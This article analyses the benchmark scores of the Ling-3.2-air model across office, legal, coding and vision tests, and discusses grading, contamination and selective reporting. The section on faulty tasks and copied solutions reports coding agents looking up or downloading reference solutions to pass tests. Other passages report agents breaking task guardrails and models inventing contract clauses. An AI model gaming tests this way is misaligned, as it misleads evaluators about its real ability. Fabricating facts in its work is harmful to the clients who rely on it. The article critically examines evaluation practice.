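Ling-3.2-air does not process sound, and SGLang's software for the predecessor rejects audio files. Given a recorded meeting, the model receives the slides and faces but not the speech. A developer can have another model transcribe the soundtrack and add the transcript to the request. For speech, Ant's hosted service offers Ming-3.0-audio-flash, which accepts recordings of up to an hour.

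The model cannot generate images, but it can write code that draws things such as web pages, charts and simple vector graphics like icons. It cannot produce photographs this way.

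## Tests of office work and documents

Ling-3.2-air scores much higher than its predecessor, Ling-3.0-flash-VL, on every office test where both models have scores. It does best on tasks in business software. Its weakest results are in legal work, where it meets most of the grading criteria but almost never produces a document that passes every check.

| Test | Predecessor | Ling-3.2-air | Best known score | Run by |
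|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA (tasks across business software) | 15.7% | 61% | 79.3% (Gemini 4 Neon, November 2026) | Artificial Analysis |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 (long office projects) | 987 | 1340 | 1811 (Claude Sonnet 5.5, November 2026) | Artificial Analysis |
| GDP.pdf (questions about long documents) | 8.4% | 16% | 33.4% (Gemini 4 Neon, November 2026) | Almost certainly Artificial Analysis |
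| SkillsBench | 42.91 | 67.82 | Unknown | Probably Ant |
| Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 (legal work) | Unknown | 0.8% | 20.8% (Astra for Law 6.2, November 2026) | Artificial Analysis |

Ant published these scores for its models but probably ran only SkillsBench itself. The tasks in AutomationBench-AA, AA-Briefcase and Harvey LAB-AA are private, so Ant could not have produced those scores alone. Anyone can download GDP.pdf, but its scores probably came from Artificial Analysis, which uses the test in an overall index that includes Ling-3.2-air. Both published GDP.pdf scores also fit the firm's practice of making 500 attempts per model, since 8.4% is 42 passes and 16% is 80.

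Artificial Analysis tests all models under the same conditions, so the gains on its tests probably come from the model rather than from a more favourable set-up.

### AutomationBench-AA

Zapier, which connects business applications, developed AutomationBench and first used it internally to help decide which models to deploy, according to its *Introducing AutomationBench*. Shepard and Salimans (2026) argue in *AutomationBench* that earlier tests rarely tested whether a model could work across several applications while also finding out how each one operates and following company policy.

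A task might start with an email from a possible customer. The agent has to add the person to the customer database, book a call in the right salesperson's calendar and tell the sales team. Company policy might forbid the agent to offer a discount. The agent works through APIs, sending structured requests to other programs instead of clicking buttons, so the test makes little use of Ling-3.2-air's ability to read images.

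AutomationBench-AA has 657 tasks from finance, human resources, marketing, operations, sales and support. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) describes 40 simulated applications, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce, which contain some irrelevant or misleading records. The agent gets one attempt at each task and at most 50 turns.

A program then inspects the data in the applications. It makes nearly 12,000 checks across all tasks, or about 18 per task. Some check objectives the agent has to achieve. The others check guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and that the agent must not break. If the agent breaks one guardrail, it gets zero for the task. Otherwise its score is the share of objectives it completed.

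If the agent in the example completes eight of ten objectives, it scores 80%, but it scores zero if it also offers the customer a forbidden discount. The published result is the average of these scores over all tasks. TechNode calls Ling-3.2-air's 61% a task completion rate, but the model probably completed far fewer than 61% of the tasks in full.

Breaking guardrails can lower a score a great deal. In July, Claude Fable 5 completed 73% of objectives but scored only 48.6%. Ling-3.2-air's 45-point gain could come from completing more objectives, breaking fewer guardrails, or both, and the published score doesn't separate them. The difference matters to companies because an unfinished task is often easier to fix than a message already sent to a customer.

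Even so, 61% is an impressive result for a model of this size. It would have put Ling-3.2-air first in July, when the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 27.8%. Other models have also improved quickly since then, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon now leads Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* leaderboard, 18 points ahead of Ling-3.2-air.

Because the tasks are private, a model can't have memorized the answers. But Zapier has published similar tasks that a developer could use for practice. If Ant used them this way, the score may overstate how well the model would handle unfamiliar software. Results also varied by department at the July launch, when models completed about a third of the objectives in finance and about 60% in support and operations.

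### AA-Briefcase and the Elo calculation

AA-Briefcase tests agents on longer projects. Artificial Analysis developed it with specialists from companies such as Google and McKinsey. Its 91 tasks, such as producing a financial model or a presentation for a company's board, are spread across four simulated projects that each last several weeks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), the source material consists of nearly 2,000 files, with more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, some of which contradict each other.

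The agent has up to 500 turns per task and can run code, but it has no internet access. It can also view images, so Ling-3.2-air can inspect a slide before submitting it. At the June launch, the two models with the best-looking documents inspected their work an average of 21 and 12 times per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which scored lower, hardly ever did.

AI judges check each document against a list of criteria. They also compare it with another model's document for the same task, once on the quality of the analysis and once on presentation. Artificial Analysis converts the criteria results into simulated matches between models and combines these with the comparisons into an Elo rating, a system best known from chess.

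Only the difference between two Elo ratings has a meaning. In the standard formula, a model that is D points ahead has this expected win rate, counting a draw as half a win:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Ling-3.2-air is 1340 − 987 = 353 points ahead of its predecessor:

1 / (1 + 10^(−353/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.131) ≈ 0.88

It should therefore win about 88% of matches between the two. The judges' actual preferences would probably be slightly more even, because Artificial Analysis's method for fitting the ratings allows for judges who sometimes prefer the weaker document.

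The scale gives GPT-5.5, at medium reasoning effort, a score of 1000. Ling-3.2-air's predecessor scored about the same, and Ling-3.2-air scores well above both. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* leaderboard with 1811. By the same formula, Ling-3.2-air would win only about 6% of matches against Claude Sonnet 5.5.

A model can win a comparison by making fewer mistakes than a weak opponent, or partly by formatting its work better, so a win rate of 88% does not mean that 88% of its documents are correct. In June, Claude Fable 5 had the highest rating but met all the criteria on only 3% of tasks. The reported results for Ling-3.2-air include only the combined rating, so they don't show how often its documents were correct.

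### GDP.pdf

GDP.pdf, from the data company Surge AI, tests whether a model can answer professional questions about long documents. Surge AI's examples include interpreting a dosage table that spans several pages and finding an indemnification clause (a promise to cover someone else's losses) in the attachments to a contract.

The 100 tasks cover 4,592 pages, or about 46 per task. Artificial Analysis gives the model the text of every page and, if the model can process images, pictures of the pages as well. The model writes a single answer without tools. The tasks have 1,275 criteria in total, almost 13 per task. Another AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judges the answer against each of its task's criteria separately, and an attempt passes only if the answer meets all of them.

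In one example from Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark*, a model must identify which types of Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, a group of connective tissue disorders, come from mutations in a particular gene. Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly named the main type and described its symptoms, but also listed a related condition as a separate type. It met 10 of 11 criteria and failed the task.

Ling-3.2-air passed 16% of attempts, almost twice as many as its predecessor. The best result under the same rules is Gemini 4 Neon's 33.4%. Surge AI's *GDP.pdf* leaderboard lists GPT-6.1 Sol at 35%, but its scores are not comparable with these because Surge AI uses a different judge and gives models the original PDF.

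A small part of Ling-3.2-air's gain might come from its longer native context window. At the resolution Artificial Analysis normally uses, a letter-size page would take about 2,000 image tokens, so 46 pages would need more than 90,000 tokens, not counting any text. If the pages don't fit in the context window, the firm reduces their resolution. It may have done this more often for the predecessor if it kept to that model's native window of 131,072 tokens.

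TechNode reported that Ant had improved the model's ability to generate PDF documents. If this refers to GDP.pdf, it is a mistake, because in that test the model only reads PDFs and answers in text. Epoch AI's *GDP.pdf* entry also describes it as a test of reading documents and answering questions. AA-Briefcase is better evidence that Ling-3.2-air can produce office documents, since some of its tasks require the model to create PDFs, spreadsheets or presentations.

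### SkillsBench

On SkillsBench, the score rose from 42.91 to 67.82. IT之家 lists the benchmark with tests of agents and workflows but does not explain the tasks or the grading. Artificial Analysis does not include SkillsBench among its tests, so Ant probably ran it. The result is consistent with the improvement on AutomationBench-AA, but it is the weakest evidence in this group because readers cannot tell what the score means in practice or whether both models ran under the same conditions.

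### Harvey LAB-AA: legal work

Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers, published its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) in May 2026. Artificial Analysis runs its own version on 120 private tasks from Harvey, five in each of 24 areas of law.

In one public example, the agent has to review the contracts of a company that is about to be bought. It looks for clauses that apply if the company changes owner or transfers a contract, then writes a report for the team handling the deal. Such a clause might let the company's largest customer cancel its contract after the sale, so missing it could cost the buyer a lot of money.

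Three AI judges grade each document against a list of criteria. A task's score is the share of judges that find the document meets every criterion. Version 1.1 also checks the document against the source files for hallucinations, or statements the model made up. A single "material" hallucination, one that would mislead a reader on an important point, reduces the task's score to zero.

Local Model Watch gives three results for Ling-3.2-air:

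- It met 87.7% of the criteria.
- It fully passed 8.3% of tasks before the hallucination check, equivalent to ten of the 120.
- It fully passed 0.8% after the check, equivalent to one task.

The test is hard for every model. In Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, OpenAI's specialised Astra for Law 6.2 has the best result, at 20.8%. The general model GPT-6.2 Astra scores 15.0%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 7.2%. These scores are not comparable with those from other versions of the test. Vals AI, for example, runs LAB with Harvey's own tools, which Artificial Analysis leaves out.

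### How 87.7% of criteria becomes 8.3% of tasks

A model can meet most criteria and still fail most tasks, because each extra criterion is another chance to fail. Suppose a task has 19 criteria, and the model has an 87.7% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all of them is:

0.877¹⁹ ≈ 0.083, or about 8%

The chance falls quickly as the list gets longer:

| Criteria in the task | Chance of meeting all of them |
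|---|---|
| 1 | 87.7% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 27% |
| 19 | 8% |
| 57 | 0.06% |

The number 19 is only an illustration that happens to match the result. Real tasks can have many more criteria, and one of Harvey's examples has 57. If every task had 57 independent criteria, Ling-3.2-air would have passed almost no tasks.

It did better than that because failures tend to cluster in the same tasks. A model that overlooks a contract misses every criterion about it, but may miss nothing on an easier task. Surge AI's early results for GDP.pdf show the same pattern. GPT-5.5 met 77% of the criteria on average and passed 25% of tasks, but with 13 independent criteria per task it would have passed only about 3%.

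By the same calculation, a model facing 13 independent criteria would double its pass rate from 8% to 16% by meeting about 87% of them instead of 82%. Ling-3.2-air's improvement on GDP.pdf may therefore be smaller than the doubled score suggests. The pass rate is still the more useful figure for someone who needs complete answers.

### Why the hallucination check removes most of the passes

A document can meet every criterion and still contain made-up statements, because most criteria concern whether the right points are included. A report that describes nine contract clauses correctly and adds an invented tenth may satisfy all the criteria about the nine. Someone would have to compare the report with the contracts to find the invented clause.

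This check removed about nine in ten of Ling-3.2-air's passes. GPT-6.2 Astra at medium effort still scored 8.1% after the check, almost the same as Ling-3.2-air scored before it. GPT-6.2 Astra met 90.5% of the criteria, not much more than Ling-3.2-air, but it averaged only 0.03 material hallucinations per task.

Finding the right points and not inventing others are therefore partly separate abilities. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, more than Astra for Law, but averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and scored 8.9%. The results don't show why Ling-3.2-air hallucinates. It may mix up details from different parts of long contracts, or fill gaps with clauses that such contracts usually contain.

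The figure of nine in ten is rough because there were only ten passes to begin with. A few different verdicts could have raised the final score to 2% or 3%, but this would hardly change the practical conclusion.

### Can the model do this work unsupervised?

Ling-3.2-air is not ready to do legal work like this without supervision. Only about one in 120 of its documents would meet the test's full standard, and a law firm that sent them straight to clients wouldn't know which one.

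The 0.8% figure exaggerates the problem in one way, because a report that misses a minor recommendation gets the same zero as a useless one, even though a client might be satisfied with it. But the hallucination check counts only errors that would mislead a reader on an important point, and most of the otherwise complete reports had at least one such error. Stanford HAI mentions a New York lawyer who faced sanctions after citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented.

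One could reply that nobody should use the model this way, and that a partly correct draft can still save a lawyer time. In *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark*, Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) describe the output as work for review, as in a large law firm, and want to show where agents can do all, some or none of a task. If a lawyer reviews it, a draft that meets 87.7% of the criteria could be valuable.

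Whether the draft is valuable depends on how long it takes to check. If the model has to cite the document and clause for every statement, the lawyer can look each one up and find invented clauses fairly quickly. Omissions are harder to find because nothing in the draft points to a clause the model missed. To be sure of finding them, the lawyer has to reread the contracts, which is much of the work the draft was supposed to save.

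Artificial Analysis also measures how often a model misses at most one or two criteria and has no material hallucinations. This measure would be a better guide to draft quality, but the reported results for Ling-3.2-air don't include it. A firm could instead give the model old cases and measure how long its lawyers take to correct the drafts.

A second model could also compare each draft with the source documents before a lawyer reads it. GPT-6.2 Astra would be an obvious candidate because it rarely hallucinates in this test, but the firm would have to send its clients' documents to OpenAI. It may have chosen a model it can run on its own machines to avoid that.

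## Tests of coding, reasoning and vision

Ling-3.2-air beats its predecessor, Ling-3.0-flash-VL, on all six coding, reasoning and vision tests for which both scores are known. Its largest gain in points is on SWE-bench Pro, a coding test, where it scored more than twice as high. But Ant's older text-only model, Ling-3.0-flash, reportedly did almost as well as Ling-3.2-air on that test.

| Test | Predecessor | Ling-3.2-air | For comparison |
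|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (adding features to real software) | 26.40 | 58.28 | 80.3 (best model by July 2026) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work on a command line) | 0% | 27% | 67.2% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 21.96 | 31.42 | No comparable score |
| BabyVision (simple visual puzzles) | 51.80 | 66.49 | 94.1 (human adults) |
| MathVision with a code interpreter | 84.31 | 95.66 | No comparable score |
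| Vision2Web (building websites from pictures) | 57.69 | 80.73 | 85.86 (Ling-3.2-flash) |

The Terminal-Bench scores probably come from Artificial Analysis, which includes the test in its overall index. Ant probably ran the other five tests itself.

### SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, tests whether an agent can add features to real programs. The agent gets a project's code from before its developers added a feature, and a description of that feature. After the agent edits the code, a program runs tests that the agent has not seen. Some check the new feature and others check that the rest of the software still works. The agent gets credit only if all of them pass.

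The public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 13.5% on this set. Leading models' scores later rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Ling-3.2-air's 58.28% would have been exceptional in 2025 but is ordinary now. In September, the coding-tool company Morph listed 65.7% for Hy4 preview and 61.7% for Qwen3.8-27B, though such lists mix results from different test conditions.

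Ant's scores of 26.40% and 58.28% match whole numbers of successes on the 731 public tasks (193 and 426), so each model probably attempted every task once.

### Terminal-Bench 4.0

In Terminal-Bench, an agent works by typing commands on a computer. In one task, it must harmonise a melody in four parts in the style of a Bach chorale. Tests then check the result, and the agent passes or fails.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks. Its team removed eight from the previous version, including two with public solutions and two that all the latest models solved every time. The team also repaired 19 tasks and gave agents eight hours per task, so that slow models would rarely run out of time.

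Artificial Analysis runs every task three times, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Ling-3.2-air passed about 53 of the resulting 198 attempts, and its predecessor apparently passed none. With so few tasks, the score could easily be off by several points. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* leaderboard, for example, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 64.8%, plus or minus 3.1 points.

Even so, the improvement is clear, but the model is still far behind the leaders. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* puts Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%.

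### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions in subjects from mathematics to ancient languages. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected questions from experts in 2024, kept only those that leading models of the time got wrong, and published the exam in January 2025. Each question has one short correct answer that a grader can compare with the model's answer.

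Ant seems to have left out the questions that include images, since its scores match 678 correct answers for Ling-3.2-air and 474 for its predecessor out of the 2,158 text-only questions. If so, Ling-3.2-air answered about 200 more questions correctly, far too many to be luck.

Artificial Analysis now uses HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions that it lists separately from the original exam, so its current scores are not comparable with Ant's.

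### BabyVision, MathVision and Vision2Web

BabyVision tests visual skills that people acquire before they can read. Its 388 puzzles include following one line through a tangle, spotting a small difference between shapes and imagining an object from another side. They require little knowledge and are hard to solve from a description in words. When the test appeared in January 2026, the best model scored 49.7 and adults scored 94.1.

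Ling-3.2-air's score corresponds to 258 correct answers, compared with 201 for its predecessor. It still gets a third of the puzzles wrong, so it may also make mistakes when reading wiring diagrams or floor plans, which mostly requires following lines.

MathVision has 3,040 problems from mathematics competitions, each with a diagram or other picture. Ant gave the models a code interpreter, so they could write and run programs as they worked. A program can, for example, try every possible arrangement in a counting puzzle, or do the algebra after the model reads the lengths off a diagram. The score of 95.66 therefore reflects the model and the tool together. The number of wrong answers fell from about 477 to 132, which leaves little room for improvement on this test.

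In Vision2Web, an agent builds websites from pictures of how they should look. The tasks range from a single page to a complete site with a working back end. Another agent clicks through the finished site to test it, and a vision model compares its appearance with the original pictures. Ant promotes its visual feedback loop for this kind of work.

Ling-3.2-air scored 80.73, slightly above the 80.20 that 杨 reports for Claude Opus 5 from the launch of Ling-3.2-flash. Such a small lead in a developer's own comparison does not show that the two models are equally good at building websites. Both scores depend on the software around the model, and Ant's set-up for them is unknown.

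### The text-only model as a baseline

Ant compares Ling-3.2-air with the September model because both can process images. For coding and written questions, Ling-3.2-air could just as reasonably be compared with Ling-3.0-flash, the text model both are derived from.

| | Ling-3.0-flash | Ling-3.0-flash-VL | Ling-3.2-air |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 56.6 (reported) | 26.40 | 58.28 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 22.7 | 21.96 | 31.42 |
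| Harness for SWE-bench Pro | OpenHands, tailored prompts | Unknown | Unknown |
| Temperature | 0.6 in tests | 0.6 in most tests, 1.0 recommended to users | 1.0 recommended to users |
| Context window | 256K in SWE-bench tests | 128K native, 256K with YaRN | 256K |

Against this baseline, the coding gain shrinks from 31.9 points to 1.7. That is 12 tasks out of 731, and another run of the same two models could reverse it. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam falls only from 9.5 points to 8.7. Ling-3.2-air therefore seems clearly better than the text-only model at answering hard questions, but not necessarily at programming.

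The 56.6% coding score is the weak point in this comparison because it is second-hand, while the exam score of 22.7 for Ling-3.0-flash comes from inclusionAI. If the coding score is wrong, there may be no puzzle.

### Did learning to see damage the model's coding?

If all the scores are right, the predecessor scored 30 points lower on SWE-bench Pro than the text model that Ant built it from. Either the visual training damaged the model's coding ability and Ant later repaired it, or Ant tested the two models under different conditions.

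Retraining a text model always risks damaging it, and the damage could have affected coding but not the exam. Unlike an exam question, a task for an agent may need dozens of correct tool calls in a row, so a small loss of reliability compounds. If a task takes 50 calls and any error ruins it, a model that gets each call right 99.5% of the time succeeds in 78% of attempts. At 98% per call, it succeeds in only 36%.

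The predecessor also did badly on agent tasks that Artificial Analysis ran, scoring 0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 15.7% on AutomationBench-AA. The text-only model has no known scores on these tests, so it may have been just as weak. Scores near zero were not unusual at the time. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models of the summer, scored only 5.1% on the previous version of the first test, Terminal-Bench 3.0.

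There is good evidence that test conditions can produce large differences. In CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety ran the same models with two harnesses, OpenAI's Codex and the simpler Terminus-2:

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | OpenAI's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

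The smaller models depended more on the harness, which matters for a model with 5.5 billion active parameters. The largest gap CAIS reports is 25 points, for GPT-5. *SWE-rebench* (2025) says that carefully engineered prompts, repeated attempts and extra checking steps also heavily influence scores on the original SWE-bench. inclusionAI used tailored prompts for Ling-3.0-flash, and those prompts may have suited the later model less well.

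The lower temperature of 0.6 may have helped the text model slightly by making its tool calls more consistent. A 128K-token context window could have hurt the predecessor more if Ant ran it without YaRN and the longer tasks did not fit.

However, Ant seems to have used the same methods for at least one test. For SkillsBench, inclusionAI ran Ling-3.0-flash three times on 87 tasks, making 261 attempts. The later models' scores, 42.91 and 67.82, correspond exactly to 112 and 177 successes in 261 attempts. If Ant was as consistent with SWE-bench Pro, the predecessor's low score reflects a real weakness.

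Different test conditions seem slightly more likely than a loss of ability to explain most of the gap. The predecessor scored four points higher than the text model on Artificial Analysis's index, which would be surprising if its coding ability had collapsed, and its exam score was nearly unchanged. But the 30-point gap is larger than any harness effect CAIS found, so some loss of ability may have contributed.

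Outsiders could settle the question by running all three models, whose weights are public, on the same 731 tasks with the same harness, prompts and settings. CAIS gave each task eight processor cores, 16 GB of memory and up to 100 minutes, and needed 2.3 terabytes of software images. A university laboratory could provide that. Until someone runs this comparison, a team that already uses Ling-3.0-flash for programming should not expect to solve twice as many tasks by switching to Ling-3.2-air.

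### Faulty tasks and copied solutions

SWE-bench Pro has become a questionable test, even when models are tested under identical conditions. OpenAI examined it in July 2026 and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and AI agents then investigated each one. A researcher reviewed the agents' findings and judged 200 tasks to be faulty. In a second review, five software engineers checked each flagged task and found 249 to be faulty.

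In one SWE-bench Pro task, the description asks for a single space but the hidden test expects two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Other tasks have tests that check so little that an incomplete solution passes. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark in February but withdrew the recommendation after finding these faults.

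Faulty benchmark tasks distort models' scores more than their ranking. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 percentage points but barely changed their order. The same probably holds for Ling-3.2-air and its relatives. Ling-3.2-air's score of 58.28% is a poor estimate of how many programming jobs it could do, but it is more useful for ranking the model against others tested with the same harness.

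Copying is a more serious problem for rankings because only some agents do it. A software project usually keeps a record of every change. If that record includes later changes, an agent can look up the feature it is supposed to write. CAIS found some agents doing this and others downloading the corrected code from the internet, so it hid the record and blocked access to GitHub.

The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June because some models had copied solutions this way. It is unknown whether Ant blocked these routes in its own tests. If it blocked them for one Ling model and not for another, that alone could explain much of the 30-point gap.

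Terminal-Bench has a similar weakness, since its tasks are public and agents have internet access. According to the benchmark's *Leaderboard integrity update*, the most common loophole is finding solutions online. The Terminal-Bench team planned to have an AI judge inspect every successful attempt submitted to the leaderboard.

### Contamination

Test tasks or their solutions can also be in a model's training data, which is called contamination. The model may then reproduce memorized answers instead of working them out. Contamination can happen by accident, because developers collect training text from the same websites where tests appear.

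OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, an older relative of SWE-bench Pro, partly because of contamination (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). *BenchChecker* (2026) estimated the effect of contamination by recalculating scores without the contaminated tasks. The top ten results on SWE-bench Verified fell by up to 11.8%, which would turn a score of 75 into 66. On the multilingual version, Multi-SWE-bench, they fell by up to 55.9%. Scores fell most on the harder tasks, so contamination can exaggerate a model's ability most where it is weakest.

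Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leader on Terminal-Bench 4.0, seems to have memorized parts of the benchmark. The instructions for the benchmark's chorale task don't say how high or low each voice may go, but the hidden tests check it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the model, when asked to list its instructions, gave the limits for all four voices, which it could hardly have guessed. In normal runs, it mentioned apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with one for the earlier Kimi K3. An automatic judge counted these cases, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

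The same study ran MaxxBench, a set of 89 familiar programming tasks whose requirements or starting code other researchers had changed. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the changed tasks may be harder than the originals, so memorization may not explain the whole drop. The original tasks came from DeepSWE, the test that Artificial Analysis chose to replace SWE-bench Pro, which suggests that a new test stays free of memorized answers for only a few months.

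None of this is evidence that Ant trained on test data. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) warns against assuming that a model learned the answers just because they were available. It found that many tests were exposed but confirmed far fewer incidents. A model may also do better on a well-known test because the test's creators chose unusually clear tasks.

Ant's open weights make it easier to investigate whether the model saw test questions in training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave base models a few solved questions and one unsolved question from a test, then let them keep writing after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test word for word, with the correct answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, an older programming test, this way. When the study counted all reproduced questions as wrong, ERNIE's average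 over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, while DeepSeek's comparable model lost 1.5 points.

Researchers could do the same with the base version of Ling-3.0-flash, which Ant published in August. If they found no sign of test data there, Ling-3.2-air could still have seen some during later training. To check for that, they would need to look for memorized test rules in the finished model, as the study did with Kimi.

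### Which scores Ant chose to report

IT之家 lists nine results for Ling-3.2-air and its predecessor, and the new model scores higher on all nine. But developers choose which test results to publish and prefer those that show improvement, so Ling-3.2-air could have got worse on a few tests that aren't listed.

Local Model Watch found at least one weak result, the 0.8% score for legal work, among the figures Ant published. But the launch coverage has no scores for many of the tests that inclusionAI ran on Ling-3.0-flash in July, including BrowseComp, which involves difficult web searches, and SWE-bench Multilingual. It also has no scores from a video test, although Ant advertises video as one of the model's three kinds of input.

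No independent repeat of Ant's coding, exam or vision tests appeared to have been published by early December. The Terminal-Bench result is the strongest evidence so far that Ling-3.2-air is better at technical work than its predecessor, because an outside firm probably tested both models in the same way.

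## The overall score and how the model compares

Ling-3.2-air scores 23 on version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests. In late November, the best proprietary model scored 65 and the best open-weight model 47. But Ling-3.2-air has the highest known score of any open-weight model with between 40 and 150 billion parameters, about ten points above the next best.

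### How the index works

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 on 27 October in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*. The four categories count equally, but the tests within them do not:

| Category | Test | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Long office projects | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Tasks across business software | 5% |
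| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Code changes that a project's maintainers would accept | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work on a command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research on a command line | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual knowledge (10%) and avoiding false answers (5%) | 15% |
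| | HLE-Diamond | Difficult expert questions | 10% |

AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, FrontierCode, CritPt and AA-Omniscience have private tasks or answers. Together they make up 60% of the index, which limits the effect of contamination.

The index mainly covers text in English. Artificial Analysis tests image input, speech and other languages separately. As Raschka points out, models that can process images receive them in GDP.pdf and HLE-Diamond, but these two tests account for only 15% of the total. None of the nine tests uses video, so the video ability that Ant advertises for Ling-3.2-air adds nothing to its score.

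### What the known results add to the score

Four of the model's component scores are known. Three are percentages, and each adds its score multiplied by its weight:

AutomationBench-AA: 61 × 0.05 = 3.05 points

GDP.pdf: 16 × 0.05 = 0.8 points

Terminal-Bench 4.0: 27 × 0.10 = 2.7 points

AA-Briefcase gives an Elo rating, which the index converts to a scale from 0 (a rating of 500) to 1 (a rating of 2500):

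(1340 − 500) / 2000 = 0.42

This adds 42 × 0.15 = 6.3 points, which brings the four tests to 12.85.

*AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)*, which copies its scores from Artificial Analysis, gives the model's total as 23.4. The five tests without known results must therefore contribute about 10.5 points. They carry 65% of the weight, so the model averages 16% on them, compared with 37% on the other four.

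Part of the difference comes from the difficulty of the tests. On Terminal-Bench-Science, for example, most open-weight models that Artificial Analysis tested for the October launch scored below 10%. Even so, the known results make the model look more capable overall than it is.

### Why 23 and 42 are not comparable

The predecessor, Ling-3.0-flash-VL, scored 42 on version 4.1.1 of the index, which contains different tests from version 5, so the scores don't show that Ant's newer model is worse. The nine tests that Artificial Analysis lists for version 4.1.1 include GPQA Diamond (science questions) and SciCode (programming problems), both since removed. Five tests that were not in version 4.1.1 make up 55% of version 5.

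The firm changes the tests as models master them. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes how version 4.0 replaced knowledge tests that had become too easy with harder business tests. Such changes can have a large effect on scores. In August, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, 2026) reported that this small model had almost caught up with much larger ones. The same model scores 20 on version 5.0.1, down from 52.

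Ling-3.0-flash-VL, the model's predecessor, had no known score on version 5 as of early December, but one can be estimated from its other results. It would earn about 4.9 points on the same four tests, 8 fewer than Ling-3.2-air. If the two models did equally well on everything else, its total would be about 15. The actual total is probably a little lower, because Ling-3.2-air also did much better on the original Humanity's Last Exam.

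The Artificial Analysis Progress Index also supports this estimate. It estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so it can compare models that were run on different tests. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Medium Open Source AI Models (40B-150B)* gives the predecessor 281 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 284. The NVIDIA model scores 13.6 on version 5.0.1 of the main index, so the predecessor would probably score about the same. Ling-3.2-air has therefore probably gained 8 to 10 points over its predecessor, rather than losing 19.

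### Why Inkling 2 Small scores higher

Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, does worse than Ling-3.2-air on two of the tests above but scores 31 overall. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gives enough of its results to see where most of its points come from:

| Test | Weight | Ling-3.2-air | Points | Inkling 2 Small | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
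| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 1340 | 6.3 | 1527 | 7.7 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 61% | 3.05 | 46% | 2.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 27% | 2.7 | 13% | 1.3 |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | 16% | 0.8 | Unknown | |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Unknown | | 25% | 3.75 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | Unknown | | 29% | 2.9 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | Unknown | | 34% | 3.4 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 5% | Unknown | | 73% | 3.65 |
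| Terminal-Bench-Science and CritPt | 25% | Unknown | | Unknown | |
| **Total** | 100% | | **23.4** | | **30.7** |

Ling-3.2-air's 15-point lead on AutomationBench-AA adds only 0.75 index points, because the test has a weight of 5%. Its lead on Terminal-Bench adds 1.4 points, but its lower rating on AA-Briefcase subtracts the same amount, so it is 0.75 points ahead across the three tests.

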